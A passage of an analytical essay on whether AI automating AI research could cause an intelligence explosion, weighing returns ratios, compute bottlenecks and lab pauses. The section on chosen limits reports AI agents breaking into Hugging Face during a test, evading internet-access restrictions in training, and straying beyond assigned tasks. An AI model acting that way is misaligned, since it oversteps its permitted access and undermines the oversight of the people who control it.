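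The engineers were judging their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But an average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the whole increase had come with the last eight points, productivity would have risen 19 percent with each one, which is above the threshold.

The threshold may have risen. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year and efficiency isn't, each extra unit of effort yields less, and the loop needs more than 15 percent a point to sustain itself. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's nine economists call their calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The paper's result is reasonable evidence that the loop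 wasn't sustaining itself over the past two years, but a weak basis for a forecast.

Ord explains that even a precise measurement wouldn't settle the question, because the strength of the feedback can change as AI improves. It could stay above the threshold for a while and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. For example, if two steps in training a model cost the same and AI can improve only one of them, making that step free would only halve the total cost.

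### How much AI research does AI already do?

Anthropic has published the most direct figure. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright report that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent six months earlier. According to Tadepalli, they divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings. People still supervise the work that Claude leads.

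If AI instantly did the 26 percent of the work that it leads, and everything else took as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI also helps with much of the other work, so the gain could be larger. Anthropic nevertheless reported that there had been no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, which is compatible with that report, though the estimate's margin of error includes a doubling.

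AI probably caused some of this speed-up. AI companies have also added staff and chips quickly, but that growth began years earlier, so it doesn't easily explain a change in late 2025. Some evidence also suggests that AI's help became more valuable around then. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025. A better training method or an unusually large model could account for the rest of the speed-up.

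A speed-up caused by AI isn't necessarily self-sustaining either. If AI assistance makes research 1.9 times as fast and then stops getting more useful, progress continues at the new pace. A self-sustaining loop would keep raising the pace, even if the company stopped hiring and buying chips.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that an AI system able to design and develop its successor entirely by itself is "not inevitable," and that the company hasn't built one yet. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now writes code faster than people at Anthropic can review it, so review has become the bottleneck. This is another example of Amdahl's law, and Anthropic can remove the bottleneck only by trusting AI to check more of the work.

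In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam looked for signs of a self-improvement loop at OpenAI and concluded from its records of real research tasks that performance was flat. That understates progress over 2026 as a whole, since the agents' success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. But he is right that an explosion should appear in such records as gains that keep accelerating, and so far the records don't clearly show that.

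### What could hold the loop back?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that an intelligence explosion requires growth to keep accelerating for a long time, and that its supporters haven't given good enough reasons to expect this. He expects diminishing returns to hinder such growth, and gives two examples. Moore's law needed 18 times as many researchers to continue at the same pace, and exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement in chess.

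Both examples are weaker than they look. Chip density doubled about 21 times between the early 1970s and 2014, while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives a returns ratio of about 5, far above the threshold. If faster chips had done the research, the feedback would have been easily strong enough to accelerate progress, at least until the time needed to build new factories slowed it.

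The chess example depends on the scale used to measure skill. Elo ratings are logarithmic, as Ord notes, so when a program's rating rises steadily, its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Thorstad's general complaint is harder to answer. Most estimates of the returns ratio for AI software are close to 1, which isn't strong evidence for even a few years of acceleration, let alone decades.

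A more immediate obstacle is that AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, while the rest went into experiments and other training. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to test their ideas.

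How much this matters depends on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, which economists again measure with an elasticity of substitution. If it is below 1, a fixed supply of computing for experiments eventually caps progress, however many AI researchers there are. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their results range from no substitution to easy substitution. Both also worked on Cunningham's paper, which describes these findings as inconclusive. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so his 49 percent may be too high.

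Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, accept that costly experiments and months-long training runs are obstacles, but think developers might get around them. For instance, researchers could test ideas on small models, and more efficient software would let them run more tests on the same chips.

Tests on small models could easily miss improvements whose benefits depend on a model's scale. Tadepalli cites work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Scale-dependent changes contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed a factor of only about 2.6. Developers might also need more chips to benefit from scale-dependent changes. In the extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms help only up to a level set by the computing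 power available for training.

The world's supply of AI computing power has been multiplying by about 3.3 each year. But the chip shortages that the IEA expects would be slow to fix, because only three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all the fast memory that AI chips need, and a new factory takes years to build.

Data centers also need land, electricity and local acceptance. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth in three years. That is about $28 billion a year, a small amount compared with the close to $1 trillion spent worldwide each year. Opposition could matter more if it spreads, but the cancellations so far can't have slowed AI progress by much.

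Money sets a broader limit. If spending on AI grew by 70 percent a year from $1 trillion, it would exceed today's entire world output in about nine years. Spending can keep growing at that pace only if AI makes the rest of the economy grow much faster too. This is possible, since better AI can earn more revenue, which pays for more chips.

These shortages don't rule out a loop that runs on software alone, using existing chips, but they make it harder to achieve. Past progress relied on efficiency and computing power rising together, so if the supply of chips stalled, software would have to improve faster just to maintain the same pace of progress.

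### A limit that people choose

Companies can also choose to slow down, as some did in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause, announced in August, in some training of its latest models, and a hold on its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

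OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models in late September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent had got around restrictions on its internet access during training. A few days later, according to Reuters, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assigned tasks.

These pauses are too short to flatten the trends. If the time horizon doubles every 89 days, a two-week pause delays the trend by about a sixth of a doubling. The companies also chose when to stop and can choose when to restart. But the pauses are evidence that people still control the loop, and that they may interrupt it for reasons that no growth model includes.

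The Next Web reports that Anthropic wants a way for laboratories in several countries to slow down or pause together and verify that the others have done the same. Anthropic argues that one company stopping alone would only change who leads. The argument is convenient for a company that wants to continue, but it is probably right as long as that company's rivals are only a few months behind.

A government that wanted to prevent an explosion would also have to decide what to slow. Efficiency is the likely bottleneck in Tadepalli's model, so reducing its returns ratio from 1.07 to 1 would be enough in that model. This would be harder than the small change suggests, because nobody knows the ratio to within a factor of two, and an outside observer couldn't tell a dangerous gain in efficiency from ordinary cost-cutting.

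Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, which are easier to observe. A government could go further and set a minimum time between generations. That would rule out a mathematical singularity however large each improvement was, but progress could still be fast. In the example with six-month generations, A grew more than three-million-fold in two and a half years.
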